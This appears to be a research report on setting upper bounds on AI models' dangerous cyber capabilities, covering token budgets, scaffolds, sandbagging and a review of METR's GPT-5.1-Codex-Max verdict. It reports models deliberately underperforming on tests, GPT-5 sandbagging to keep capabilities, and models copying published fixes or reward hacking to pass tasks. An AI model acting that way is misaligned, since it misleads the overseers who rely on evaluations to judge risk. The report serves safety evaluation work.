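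An evaluator can also look for clusters of tasks that need slightly more than its budget. In cybersecurity and software engineering, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens that any tested agent used to solve it. The number of tokens rose roughly as a power of the human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. A tenfold larger budget would therefore reach tasks that take a person between ten times as long (for an exponent of 1.0) and about 27 times as long (for 0.7).

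Suppose the longest tasks the model solved with 10 million tokens would take a person one hour, and 70 of the failed tasks would take between one and ten hours. All 70 might be within the criminal group's reach, and solving them would bring the total to 110 of the 200 tasks, or 55%. The developer would then have a specific reason not to assume diminishing returns. The assumption would be easier to defend if nearly all the failed tasks would take a person several weeks. AISI cautions that individual tasks vary considerably around the trend, and it still lists as an open question whether runs with smaller token budgets can predict performance with larger ones.

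### One scaffold's curve

A bound extrapolated from the capability curve leaves out the search shortfall, because it applies only to the evaluator's own method. Under diminishing returns per doubling,

C(e₁) ≤ 36.6% + the search shortfall at the group's budget.

A shortfall of more than 13.4 points, or about 27 tasks, would therefore overturn the verdict. If concavity is assumed on the log-odds scale, a shortfall of more than 5.7 points would be enough. The fixed cap G doesn't need this correction, because it covers the whole elicitation gap.

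Assuming diminishing returns for true capability itself would not solve the problem. The evaluator has only lower bounds on C(e), and lower bounds at two budgets don't limit how steeply C(e) rises between them. True capability can also accelerate when no single method does. Suppose a second scaffold solves 2%, 10% and 18% of the tasks at 2.5, 5 and 10 million tokens. The evaluator would probably reject it, since the first scaffold solves 20% at 10 million. But if both keep gaining at the same rate per doubling, the second would reach 44.6% at 100 million tokens and the first only 36.6%. The best available result would rise by 5 points per doubling at first, and by 8 after the second scaffold overtook the first.

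Liu and colleagues found that the best number of parallel sessions increases with the token budget. On a problem about packing shapes, they divided 100 million tokens among three parallel sessions. The result was rated 264 Elo points above that of one long session (equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons) and 355 points above that of ten short sessions. In the *EdgeBench* experiments, by contrast, agents did better when they continued from their earlier work than when they restarted independently.

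People working alongside the model could change the curve further. Liu and colleagues compared coding agents with past human contestants on programming contest problems that take days. The agents' progress levelled off within their runs of up to 72 hours, while the strongest contestants kept improving and overtook them. If the criminal group includes someone comparably skilled at breaking into networks, its results with the model may keep improving after the evaluator's unaided agent slows down.

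## How large measured elicitation gains have been

A developer that assumes a cap on the elicitation gap needs evidence for that cap. In the running example, the cap has to be below 30 percentage points. Researchers have measured how much a model gains when they raise its budget, change its scaffold or train it further, and the gains range from almost nothing to more than 60 points. A measured gain is only a lower bound on the gap, because untried methods might have done better. A cautious cap should therefore be at least as large as the largest gain measured on similar tasks.

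### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues published the broadest study of token budgets in June 2026. Its main part tests three successive releases each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. Each model made five runs per task with feedback on its answers and five without. For two further benchmarks, both in cybersecurity, the team reused AISI's earlier results, which cover ten models on one and five on the other.

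The team compared scores at each benchmark's usual published budget with scores at a larger one. The last column below shows the average gain per doubling of the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain and spread across models (points) | Gain per doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 1.9 |
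| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | less than 0.1 |

TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, seems to gain little because its usual budget is already 7.3 million tokens, and raising that to 10 million is less than half a doubling. Per doubling, it gained almost as much as FrontierMath. In its summary of this work, AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%, but it does not say whether this means percentage points.

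On FrontierMath, the budget rose tenfold, as it does between the evaluator and the criminal group in the running example. Adding the average gain to the example's measured pass rate of 20% gives about 32%. But gains varied widely between models. Gains cannot be negative under the study's cumulative scoring, so if the spread of 11.0 is a standard deviation, at least one of the six models must have gained about 20 points or more. A 20-point gain would raise the example's pass rate to 40%.

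Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. On FrontierMath, the gain was nearly the same with or without feedback. The results with feedback are more relevant to the criminal group, which can tell when it has succeeded.

### Which curves had levelled off

To judge whether a curve was still rising, McFadyen and colleagues took the gain over the last doubling of the budget and converted it to a rate per tenfold increase:

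g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2).

They described growth as weak if g was below 1 percentage point, which means a gain of less than 0.3 percentage points in the last doubling. This test is so strict that, with 100 tasks and five runs per task, two late successes in 500 runs are enough for the curve to count as still rising. On FrontierMath, which had only 12 tasks, one late success is enough.

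A plateau of this kind would let a developer cap the effort gain of its own scaffold at 1 point. If later doublings add no more than the last one did, another tenfold increase in tokens adds less than 1 point. The curve in the running example is far from a plateau, since it rose by 5 points in the last doubling, a rate of 16.6 points per tenfold increase.

The closest published match to the tasks in the example is AISI's set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which are hacking exercises in which the model must find a secret string. All ten models tested on them were still improving at 50 million tokens. All six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million tokens, as were three of the five tested on The Last Ones at 100 million. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models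 levelled off early and the later ones mostly kept improving. Results were mixed on SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. HealthBench was the only benchmark on which every model levelled off, and they all did so within the first 16,000 tokens.

### Flat curves with room above them

The flat HealthBench curve is evidence of a ceiling only for one long run per question. When the team divided the same total budget among ten shorter runs and kept the best result, the share of answers above a fixed quality mark rose from 50% to 78%. A developer who took the flat curve as the model's limit would have set the upper bound at least 28 percentage points too low.

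Some of those 28 points are probably noise. A small language model marked the answers, and its scores differed from those of two stronger markers by a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. Choosing the best of ten answers favours the ones that the marker overrated, so these errors probably do not cancel out, although McFadyen and colleagues expect them to because they were as often too low as too high. This is a much smaller problem for Humanity's Last Exam, where the marker accepted only one wrong answer in 2,186 and ten shorter runs still added 19 points.

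Scores on SWE-Bench Pro also barely rose with the token budget. Almost doubling it added 0.3 points, while letting the models submit more than one answer per run added 14.4. An evaluator who allowed only one submission could have raised the token budget indefinitely without finding most of that gain.

A curve can also flatten because the runs stop early. The study used a second language model to end a run when it classified at least three answers in a row as equivalent. In the runs without feedback, this rule ended 92% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro, 94% on FrontierMath and all of them on HealthBench. Most of these runs stopped before the token limit, so raising it further would have changed little. The models may have stopped producing new approaches, but a scaffold that prompted them to try a different one might have raised their scores.

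Faulty tasks can also produce a plateau. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks in the original benchmark and repaired or removed 480 of them. Many of the faults could make a correct solution fail. For example, some tests checked for behaviour that was not in the instructions, and some grading programs crashed or ran out of memory. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remained. The older models in McFadyen's study had averaged about 67% on 100 of the original tasks, and an OpenAI audit cited by Dan and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the original tasks were broken. Some of those models may therefore have been close to solving every task that could be solved. If so, their flat curves would be weak evidence of how much extra tokens help on hard tasks that work properly.

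### Cyber tasks at larger budgets

AISI's cyber results are more relevant to the running example. Models solved 8% of the tasks only when given more than 10 million tokens. Adding those tasks would raise a pass rate of 20% to at most 28%, and by less if the models solved them on only some attempts. But the 8% covers only budgets up to 50 million tokens, and AISI reports that the latest models scored higher with 100 million or more.

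In AISI's March 2026 study of simulated network attacks, raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens, the same range as in the example, improved performance by up to 59%. A relative gain of that size would raise a 20% pass rate to about 32%, but the study measured progress through the steps of an attack, not the share of attacks completed. In May 2026, AISI wrote in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that performance on these attacks would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

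AISI also estimates time horizons for its shorter cyber tasks, using a success rate of 80% instead of METR's 50%. For the best current models, the horizon rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more.

If the horizon rises sevenfold with 20 times the tokens, that is equivalent to a rise of about 4.5 times with ten times the tokens. This is less than the 10 to 27 times implied by AISI's data on the successful runs that used the fewest tokens. The two measures differ because those runs show what some agent managed once, while the horizon requires one model to succeed four times out of five. The criminal group's extra tokens may therefore add fewer tasks that it can complete reliably than those runs suggest. However,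 the group may not need reliability if one success against a valuable target is enough.

### Training and scaffolding in 2024

METR ran an early experiment on the elicitation gap in 2024, using 195 tasks and several versions of GPT-4. With a basic scaffold, GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks before OpenAI's post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% with the same scaffold. METR then improved the prompts, added tools and trained a second model on nearly 9,000 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The pass rate rose to 38%.

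The 25-point gain from post-training suggests that testing an unfinished model can understate its capability. An evaluator who receives the finished model already has most of that gain, so the last 8 points are a better guide to what further elicitation might add. Those 8 points were not statistically significant, but for an upper bound on capability, the top of the plausible range matters more than whether the range includes zero. Each pass rate had a margin of error of about 6 points, so if the errors were independent, the gain could have been anywhere from about zero to 16 points.

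METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. That may have been true of METR's mixed set of tasks, but GPT-4 Turbo, which is closely related to a model METR tested, gained 66 points on buffer overflows from a scaffold designed for them. METR's agents had also stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task. A developer who treated that as the limit for all tasks would have missed nearly all the gains that AISI later measured on cyber tasks.

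### Changing the scaffold but not the model

Comparisons of scaffolds bear more directly on the search shortfall because the model stays the same. Many published differences are large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. The paper also cites a leaderboard on which the same model's score varied by up to nearly 48 points between scaffolds.

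Some of these differences have mundane causes. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes an earlier comparison in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A careful evaluator should find and fix a fault like that. Until then, the fault is part of the search shortfall, and a 54-point shortfall would overturn the verdict in the running example.

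Chance also contributes, since two runs of the same model and scaffold rarely give the same score. Liu and Han therefore compared changing the scaffold with rerunning the same one, using seven models and three widely used scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold typically altered 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model altered 26%. On a larger set of 447 tasks, which four of the models attempted, eight of the twelve pairwise differences between scaffolds were 5 points or less.

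The exceptions depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, the OpenCode scaffold trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points, probably because it did not continue answers that had hit a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, by 14 points on the hard tasks. The scaffold that worked best with an earlier model may not work best with a new one, so an evaluator needs to try several.

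These results make it plausible to set a low cap on one part of the search shortfall. If an evaluator uses a good general scaffold on ordinary software tasks, switching to another ready-made scaffold will probably add only a few points, and occasionally 10 to 15. But Liu and Han did not try to build the best possible scaffold for their tasks. Three similar scaffolds can score about the same and all fall well short of a specialised one, as the first scaffolds for GPT-4 Turbo did.

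The scaffolds differed more in cost. With one model, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much to run as the cheapest. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found differences of 0 to 8 points in the pass rate on 50 tasks, but a 40-fold difference in the tokens used per solved task. This matters for true capability because a more efficient scaffold can do more work with a fixed token budget. If the criminal group's scaffold needs a quarter of the evaluator's tokens for the same work, it can do as much with 100 million tokens as the evaluator's can with 400 million. At 5 points per doubling, those two extra doublings would raise the extrapolated pass rate from 36.6% to 46.6%.

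Liu and Han found that scaffolds scoring equally well with a generous token budget can be about 20 points apart with a tight one. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three scaffolds scored about 83%. When Liu and Han counted every run with more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure, the scores fell to 53.5%, 49.2% and 33.7%. They applied this limit after the runs had finished, so the agents could not adapt by using fewer tokens.

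Evaluators also need to check that a gain from a new scaffold is genuine. When Liu and Han gave models web access in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of their runs, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the web. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it appeared to have solved. When they blocked the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Evaluators who compare a scaffold with web access to one without could mistake such copying for better elicitation.

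### Improving an agent with a small budget

Attackers can also use the model to improve its own prompts and scaffold. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated attacker eight hours on one H100 GPU, which cost less than $36. The attacker could not use a stronger model or outside knowledge. Its model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, solved on average 58% of 36 hacking exercises in a single attempt. The best use of the eight hours raised this by more than 40%, to at least 81%.

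The most effective technique was to have the model read the record of each failed attempt and rewrite the prompt for the next one. This worked better than plain repetition, which is how most developers' tests had allowed for persistent attackers. Fine-tuning the model on 33 of its own successful runs from other exercises also improved its results on the test. Twice as much training on the same runs made its solutions less varied, so repeated attempts became less useful. In a further experiment, the model redesigned its scaffold and found better versions, although the results fluctuated a lot.

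The 40% gain requires a target that can be attacked repeatedly from the same starting point, such as a program on the attacker's own computer. A real server may lock an account after a few failed logins, so the attacker has to make improvements in advance by fine-tuning the model or redesigning its scaffold, which Wei and colleagues found uses more computing power. Their result therefore applies better to finding flaws in copied software than to breaking into a live network. They still consider the test conservative, because real attackers could add tools, study the failures themselves or use more advanced training.

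### Whether past gaps predict new ones

To use a past gain to set an upper bound on a new model's capability, a developer has to decide what to assume will stay the same. Wei and colleagues' result can be applied to the model that scored 20% in at least four ways.

| What stays the same | Predicted pass rate |
|---|---|
| Relative gain of 40% | 28% |
| Gain of 23 percentage points | 43% |
| Gain in log-odds | 44% |
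| Share of failed tasks that become successes (55%) | 64% |

The last prediction is above the threshold and the other three are below it, though all four use the same experiment. That experiment gives no reason to prefer one prediction over the others. A developer would need results from models with different starting scores to see which measure changes least.

The choice of measure also affects whether scaffolds seem to matter less for newer models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that, depending on the scaffold, GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% on software problems, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The gap fell from 15.6 to 4.4 percentage points, but only from 20% to 16% as a share of the tasks that the weaker scaffold had failed. The Claude figures mix two models, so they may overstate the effect of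 the scaffold.

Gains from larger budgets seem to be growing, at least on some kinds of task. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's curve rose once it had begun to solve tasks. The newer model had the steeper curve in 12 of the 15 possible pairs of models on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and in almost every pair on the capture-the-flag tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, it did in 8 of 15, about what one would expect by chance.

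This trend weakens any cap based on the largest past gain. If a developer has measured the gains for n earlier models, and the new model and each earlier one are equally likely to have the largest gain, the chance that the new model sets a record is 1/(n + 1). This is about 14% with six earlier models, and the developer would need 19 to reduce it to 5%. But if gains grow with each generation, as they nearly always did on the capture-the-flag tasks, the next model will probably exceed the record, however many earlier models the developer has measured.

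Newer models may gain less than older ones from some other techniques. In the same study, splitting the budget among ten runs helped newer models less on all five benchmarks where the team tested this. A cap based on older models' gains could therefore be too low for a larger token budget and too high for repeated attempts.

Much of the academic literature covers old models, which makes this problem worse. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined papers that evaluate language models and compared each tested model with the best one available at the time. In the median paper, the gap was larger than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing each year. The gap was about a third as large in papers that gave their test dates, so part of it may come from guessing the dates for the others. Only about a fifth of the papers on reasoning models reported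 whether reasoning was switched on. A developer who collects elicitation gains from such papers often won't be able to tell what the evaluators changed.

In the running example, a developer might add the average FrontierMath gain of about 12 points to the largest scaffold difference that Liu and Han measured, 14 points. The upper bound would then be 46%, just below the threshold. At least one model must have gained 20 points or more on FrontierMath, and using 20 points instead of 12 would raise the bound to 54%. Neither the FrontierMath gains nor the scaffold difference was measured on hacking tasks, and a specialised scaffold could add more than 14 points.

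The developer could get better evidence from its own past tests. For a model that outside security experts have used for a year or more, it could compare its original score with the best result anyone has since achieved on the same tasks at 100 million tokens. The difference would measure how far its own team had fallen short, on the right kind of task and at the right token budget. A new model might gain more from extra tokens than the older one did, so its cap would need a margin for that.

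## When the model may be holding back

Every upper bound below 100% so far assumes that the model tried to solve the tasks. A sandbagging model deliberately underperforms, so its failures do not show what it cannot do. If the developer cannot rule out sandbagging, the upper bound returns to 100%, whichever of the earlier assumptions it relies on.

### One cause that defeats every bound

Suppose the model in the running example could solve 30% of the tasks with 2.5 million tokens, 45% with 5 million and 60% with 10 million, but holds back and solves only 20% each time. The evaluator sees a flat curve, and if the developer assumes diminishing returns per doubling, the upper bound at 100 million tokens is also 20%. That is lower than the 36.6% bound for the rising curve in the original example, even though this model's true capability is already above the threshold. A plateau can support a cap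 on further gains only if the model was doing its best at every budget.

The other assumptions fail for the same reason. An evaluator that spends more than the criminal group gives the model more chances to succeed, but the model may not take them. A low pass rate on a necessary step limits the possible pass rate on the whole task only if the model tried that step. If a developer ranks models by their test scores, a sandbagging model may rank below one it could easily beat. The gains measured on earlier, cooperative models don't show how much capability a new model is hiding.

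A developer therefore gains less than it might expect by combining several arguments. If three arguments each had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 0.1%. But if there is a 5% chance that the model is sandbagging, and sandbagging defeats all three, that chance is at least 5%.

### What behaviour alone can show

Ahmed Mahran's *What Lies Beyond Perception*, from October 2026, uses a formal model to explain why test results cannot rule out sandbagging. It describes the evaluator and the examinee (the AI model under test) by which inputs each can tell apart. Two inputs belong to the same cell if the party cannot distinguish them, and all its cells together form its partition. If P(s) is what the examinee perceives when it receives input s, and E turns perceptions into replies, then

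reply to s = E(P(s)).

Two inputs in the same cell must therefore get the same reply.

In Mahran's example, the inputs are 20 worked solutions, one for each combination of valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. The evaluator reads only the final answer, so it sorts the solutions into ten groups of two. An examinee that also reads the reasoning can ignore it and reply as if it had seen only the answer. The evaluator then cannot distinguish it from an examinee that cannot read the reasoning. But an examinee that mistakes every 8 for a 3 has to give the same reply to 3s and 8s, so it will get at least one of them wrong if they need different replies.

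An examinee can act on a distinction only if it perceives that distinction, so passing a test gives a lower bound on what it can distinguish. Because it can also ignore a distinction it perceives, failing gives an upper bound only if the examinee cooperates, meaning that it passes whenever its perception allows.

A more skilled evaluator can help if a model imitates a weaker model imperfectly, but no evaluator can detect an exact imitation from behaviour alone. A model that could solve 120 of the 200 tasks might give exactly the same replies as a model that can solve only 40, and no further testing of the unchanged model would reveal this.

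### Premises and ways around them

The result assumes that the examinee carries no memory from one test to the next, can draw every distinction that the weaker model draws, and imitates that model exactly. The evaluator sees only the examinee's replies. Mahran proves that suitable replies exist but does not show that a real model could work them out or would choose to give them. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) had only "mediocre success" in training a model to mimic a weaker one's answers. This suggests that exact imitation was difficult for older models, but it offers little reassurance about current ones.

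The theory also concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for solving a task but not sufficient. A language model that can copy its prompt can tell any two prompts apart, but it may be unable to break into a server. So even if the model cooperates, the developer still needs the earlier assumptions about search and effort to get an upper bound on its pass rate.

Imperfect sandbagging sometimes shows in the score. On 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, a model that guesses will get 12 or fewer right only about once in a thousand tests, so a score that low suggests the model knows the answers and is avoiding them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. The check would not work on the hacking tasks, because a model that cannot find a secret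 string and one that chooses not to submit it both score zero.

An evaluator can also use evidence that the model does not control, such as a system log it cannot edit. Measurements of the model's internal activity may help too, to the extent that it cannot shape them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that a model's internal computation changes systematically when it sandbags.

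In practice such measurements can be hard to interpret. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team build five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests, and a second team try to identify those two. The second team spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and measurements of internal activity, and classified only one model correctly. The internal measurements flagged one of the sandbagging models but also raised false alarms.

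The theorem applies only to a fixed model, so another way around it is to change the model. Tice and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random noise to models' weights. This normally makes a model worse, but it often improved models that were underperforming on purpose, probably because it disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the skill. One of them, Mistral Large, had underperformed without being told to. Mahran points out that the evidence for this case is thin, since it comes from one model and includes two runs on 30 arithmetic problems.

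### Restoring a bound through training

Fine-tuning also changes the model, and Clymer's essay for Redwood Research sets out when it could restore an upper bound. The developer trains the model on one set of dangerous tasks and tests it on another. The argument has three premises:

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training signal penalises underperformance.
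3. Training removes the underperformance that it penalises.

The first can fail when there are few tasks. Clymer imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who randomly puts five in the training set and five in the test set. If the model holds back on only one of the ten, there is an even chance that this task is in the test set and the model is never trained on it.

A threshold based on an average is easier to protect from a model that holds back. To score 20% when it could reach 50%, the model in the running example would have to hold back on at least 60 of the 200 tasks. If the developer draws 20 training tasks at random from the same large family, the chance that none is of a kind the model holds back on is at most 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. With only five training tasks, that chance could be as high as 17%.

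This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in training and in testing. A model that recognised the difference might do its best only during training. Developers also sometimes make the training and test sets different on purpose, to avoid teaching the skill they want to measure. There is less reason to do that here, because true capability includes any skill that the criminal group could afford to teach. If the developer's training adds more skill than that, the upper bound will be too high, which is the safer error.

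Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct demonstration of a task from the test brought out the full performance of every sandbagging model. Training on tasks where the models were not holding back did not have this effect, nor did training them to stop refusing requests.

### Graders who cannot recognise the best performance

For the hacking tasks, a program can check the secret string, so training can penalise every failure regardless of how much the graders know. Many dangerous tasks have no such check. Suppose human graders give full marks to any attack plan as good as the best they could write themselves, and such plans work half the time. If the model could write plans that work 80% of the time, training would not reward it for doing better than 50%, and the final test could understate its ability by 30 percentage points.

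Graders can partly compensate by taking more time. Clymer notes that a person can spend a week evaluating something an AI agent produced in five minutes. This helps until the agent's best work is so far beyond the graders that they cannot recognise it even after a week.

Human demonstrations have a similar weakness, because the approach that works best for a person may not work best for the model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to copy the experts could score lower than it would using its own approach.

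### Whether training recovers hidden performance

There is a good argument that training should quickly stop a model from deliberately underperforming. If the model can reduce its training loss just by no longer choosing to underperform, a few examples may be enough, as they are for removing refusals. Models may also do badly because they are generally averse to harmful tasks. Clymer expects ordinary "helpful-only" training to remove a tendency like this if it appears across many tasks, but not necessarily to remove sandbagging aimed at the most important tasks.

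The experiments mostly support this argument, at least for models that researchers deliberately built to underperform. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (August 2026), Le, Tan and Williams-King matched fine-tuning by intervening in the internal activity of eleven such models without changing their weights. They recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance. For a model that scores 20% and could score 60%, a 94% recovery would raise the score to 57.6%. However, the pattern they used depended on whether prompting, supervised training or reinforcement learning had caused the underperformance, so a method that works on one kind of sandbagging may miss another.

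Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts, is less dependable. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that reinforcement learning failed to recover hidden performance in purpose-built models, whereas supervised training on worked examples recovered it quickly. But a developer can supply worked examples only for tasks that someone already knows how to do.

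Researchers can check these recoveries because they know what each model could do before they made it underperform. Nobody has that baseline for a new leading model. Taylor and colleagues warn that models deliberately made to sandbag may be easier to elicit than one that starts sandbagging on its own. Both sandbagging models in their main experiment also came from the same base model. If a skill developed without direct training, for example through learning over a month-long task, fine-tuning might fail to bring it out at all.

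### What developers reported in 2026

A model that underperforms only on tests has to be able to recognise them. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that leading models can already distinguish tests from real use with high reliability. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the internal activity of its Claude Sonnet 5 appeared to reflect this distinction, but that the effect on the model's behaviour had so far been modest.

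Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report was more cautious. According to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company considered it possible that its models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. It also said that a model could lower its score on a dangerous-capability test because a person told it to or by its own choice, perhaps to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings, citing evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

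Evaluators often measure test awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. This could mean the newer model recognises fewer tests, or only that it mentions them less often.

Reviews of transcripts have the same limitation, because the model under test wrote the transcripts. According to a summary titled *Sandbagging*, Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 test transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort. This is a reasonable way to find a model that openly gives up, but it is less reliable for finding one that hides its intentions.

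When Clymer wrote the essay in 2025, models did not seem capable of targeted sandbagging. Later that year, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 had underperformed in constructed tests to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Because GPT-5 could sandbag when the situation rewarded it, a developer can no longer assume that its model cannot. The tests do not show how often GPT-5 sandbagged in ordinary testing.

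### Writing cooperation down as an assumption

Anthropic's risk reports already treat the problem partly as a separate premise. The February 2026 report has a subsection on whether sandbagging could distort the assessment of capabilities, and the April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses hidden reasoning and secret keeping under their own headings. In the August report, Anthropic claims that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic acknowledges many of the report's other claims would fail if this one were false.

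For a capability bound, the assumption should include a number. Let h be the largest share of tasks, in percentage points, on which the model held back at any tested budget. If the developer also assumes diminishing returns per doubling and no other search shortfall, the upper bound in the running example becomes

36.6% + 2.66 × h.

Each point of h raises the bound by more than a point because holding back can lower the measured slope as well as the measured score. Suppose the model held back nothing at 2.5 million tokens, 2.5 points at 5 million and 5 points at 10 million. Its full performance would then have been 10%, 17.5% and 25%, a gain of 7.5 points per doubling. At that rate, it would reach 49.9% at 100 million tokens. The developer therefore has to show that the model held back on no more than about 5% of the tasks, or ten out of 200.

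Fine-tuning can provide evidence about h if the developer can say how well it works. Suppose training raises the score at 10 million tokens from 20% to 24%, and the whole increase is performance that the model had been hiding. If training recovers a fraction ρ of hidden performance, the amount still hidden is

4 × (1 − ρ) / ρ points.

This is about 0.3 points if training recovers 94%, as in the best experiments on built models, but 4 points if it recovers half and 12 if it recovers a quarter. If training doesn't raise the score at all, the formula gives zero for any ρ above zero. The result would be the same if the model were hiding a great deal and training had recovered none of it, so it is less reassuring than it looks.

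The developer should therefore state h, the training it used and its reasons for expecting that training to work on this model. It also needs evidence that does not depend on the test scores. Anthropic plans to rely partly on monitoring after deployment, which could reveal abilities that a model did not show in testing. Mowshowitz doubts that the company would notice such abilities, because it learned only from a later review that models in one of its evaluations had hacked real websites through unintended internet access. Monitoring can also come too late to inform a decision about release.

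## A published below-threshold verdict examined premise by premise

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. METR tested it before release and judged it a low-risk improvement on GPT-5. METR also thought that OpenAI's models were unlikely, over the next six months, to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or to achieve what it calls rogue replication (obtaining computing resources and keeping themselves running without human help). *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* lists the assumptions behind these conclusions and reports how several checks changed the main result, so a reader can work out which parts of the upper limit on capability come from measurements and which from assumptions.

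### The argument as an upper bound

The argument uses time horizons instead of pass rates. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR considers any horizon below 20 hours too short for a model to pose either danger.

Let h be the measured horizon, k the factor by which better elicitation would raise it, and g the growth in the horizon of OpenAI's models over the following six months. The upper bound holds if

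h × k × g < 20 hours.

METR's worst case for h × g is 13 hours 25 minutes, so k has to be below 20/13.4, or about 1.49, for the verdict to hold. If better elicitation would have raised the horizon by half, the worst case would be just over 20 hours. METR argues that it did not underestimate the model by enough to matter, but it does not give a number for k.

The verdict needs four premises:

1. The measured horizon is about right for METR's own methods.
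2. Better methods would not have raised it much, and the model did not hold back.
3. OpenAI's models improve no faster than they have in the past.
4. A model with a horizon below 20 hours cannot do either of the dangerous things.

### How far each check moved the estimate

METR reran its analysis under assumptions more favourable to the model, and tried other ways of running it.

| Change | 50% time horizon | Difference from 2h42m |
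|---|---|---|
| Seven faulty tasks removed | 3h28m | +28% |
| Reward hacks counted as successes | about 3h50m | +42% |
| Both | about 5h15m (2h to 17.4h) | +94% |
| OpenAI's Codex scaffold | under 1 hour | lower |
| More than 5 million tokens per attempt | modest gains | small |

The faulty tasks had ambiguous instructions or required tools that the agent did not have. METR found them by reading failed runs, so removing them could only help the model. METR calls this procedure highly biased, but the bias raises the estimate, which is safe for an upper bound. Removing the same tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by the same 28%, which shows that the comparison between the two models was fair. The faulty tasks still matter for the 20-hour limit, because that limit is an absolute number.

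METR counts reward hacks (runs where the model cheated) as failures, and its reviewers judged the cases they found to be unambiguous. These runs don't show whether the model could have solved the tasks without cheating, so the cautious bound counts them as successes. Counting them this way and removing the faulty tasks puts the top of the confidence interval at 17.4 hours. That is already above METR's worst case for the following April, and 15% growth would take it past 20 hours.

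### Why 14 runs were worth an hour

A monitor built on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible reward hacks, and METR's reviewers confirmed 14 of them, about 4% of all runs. Counting these 14 as successes instead of failures raised the estimate by about an hour.

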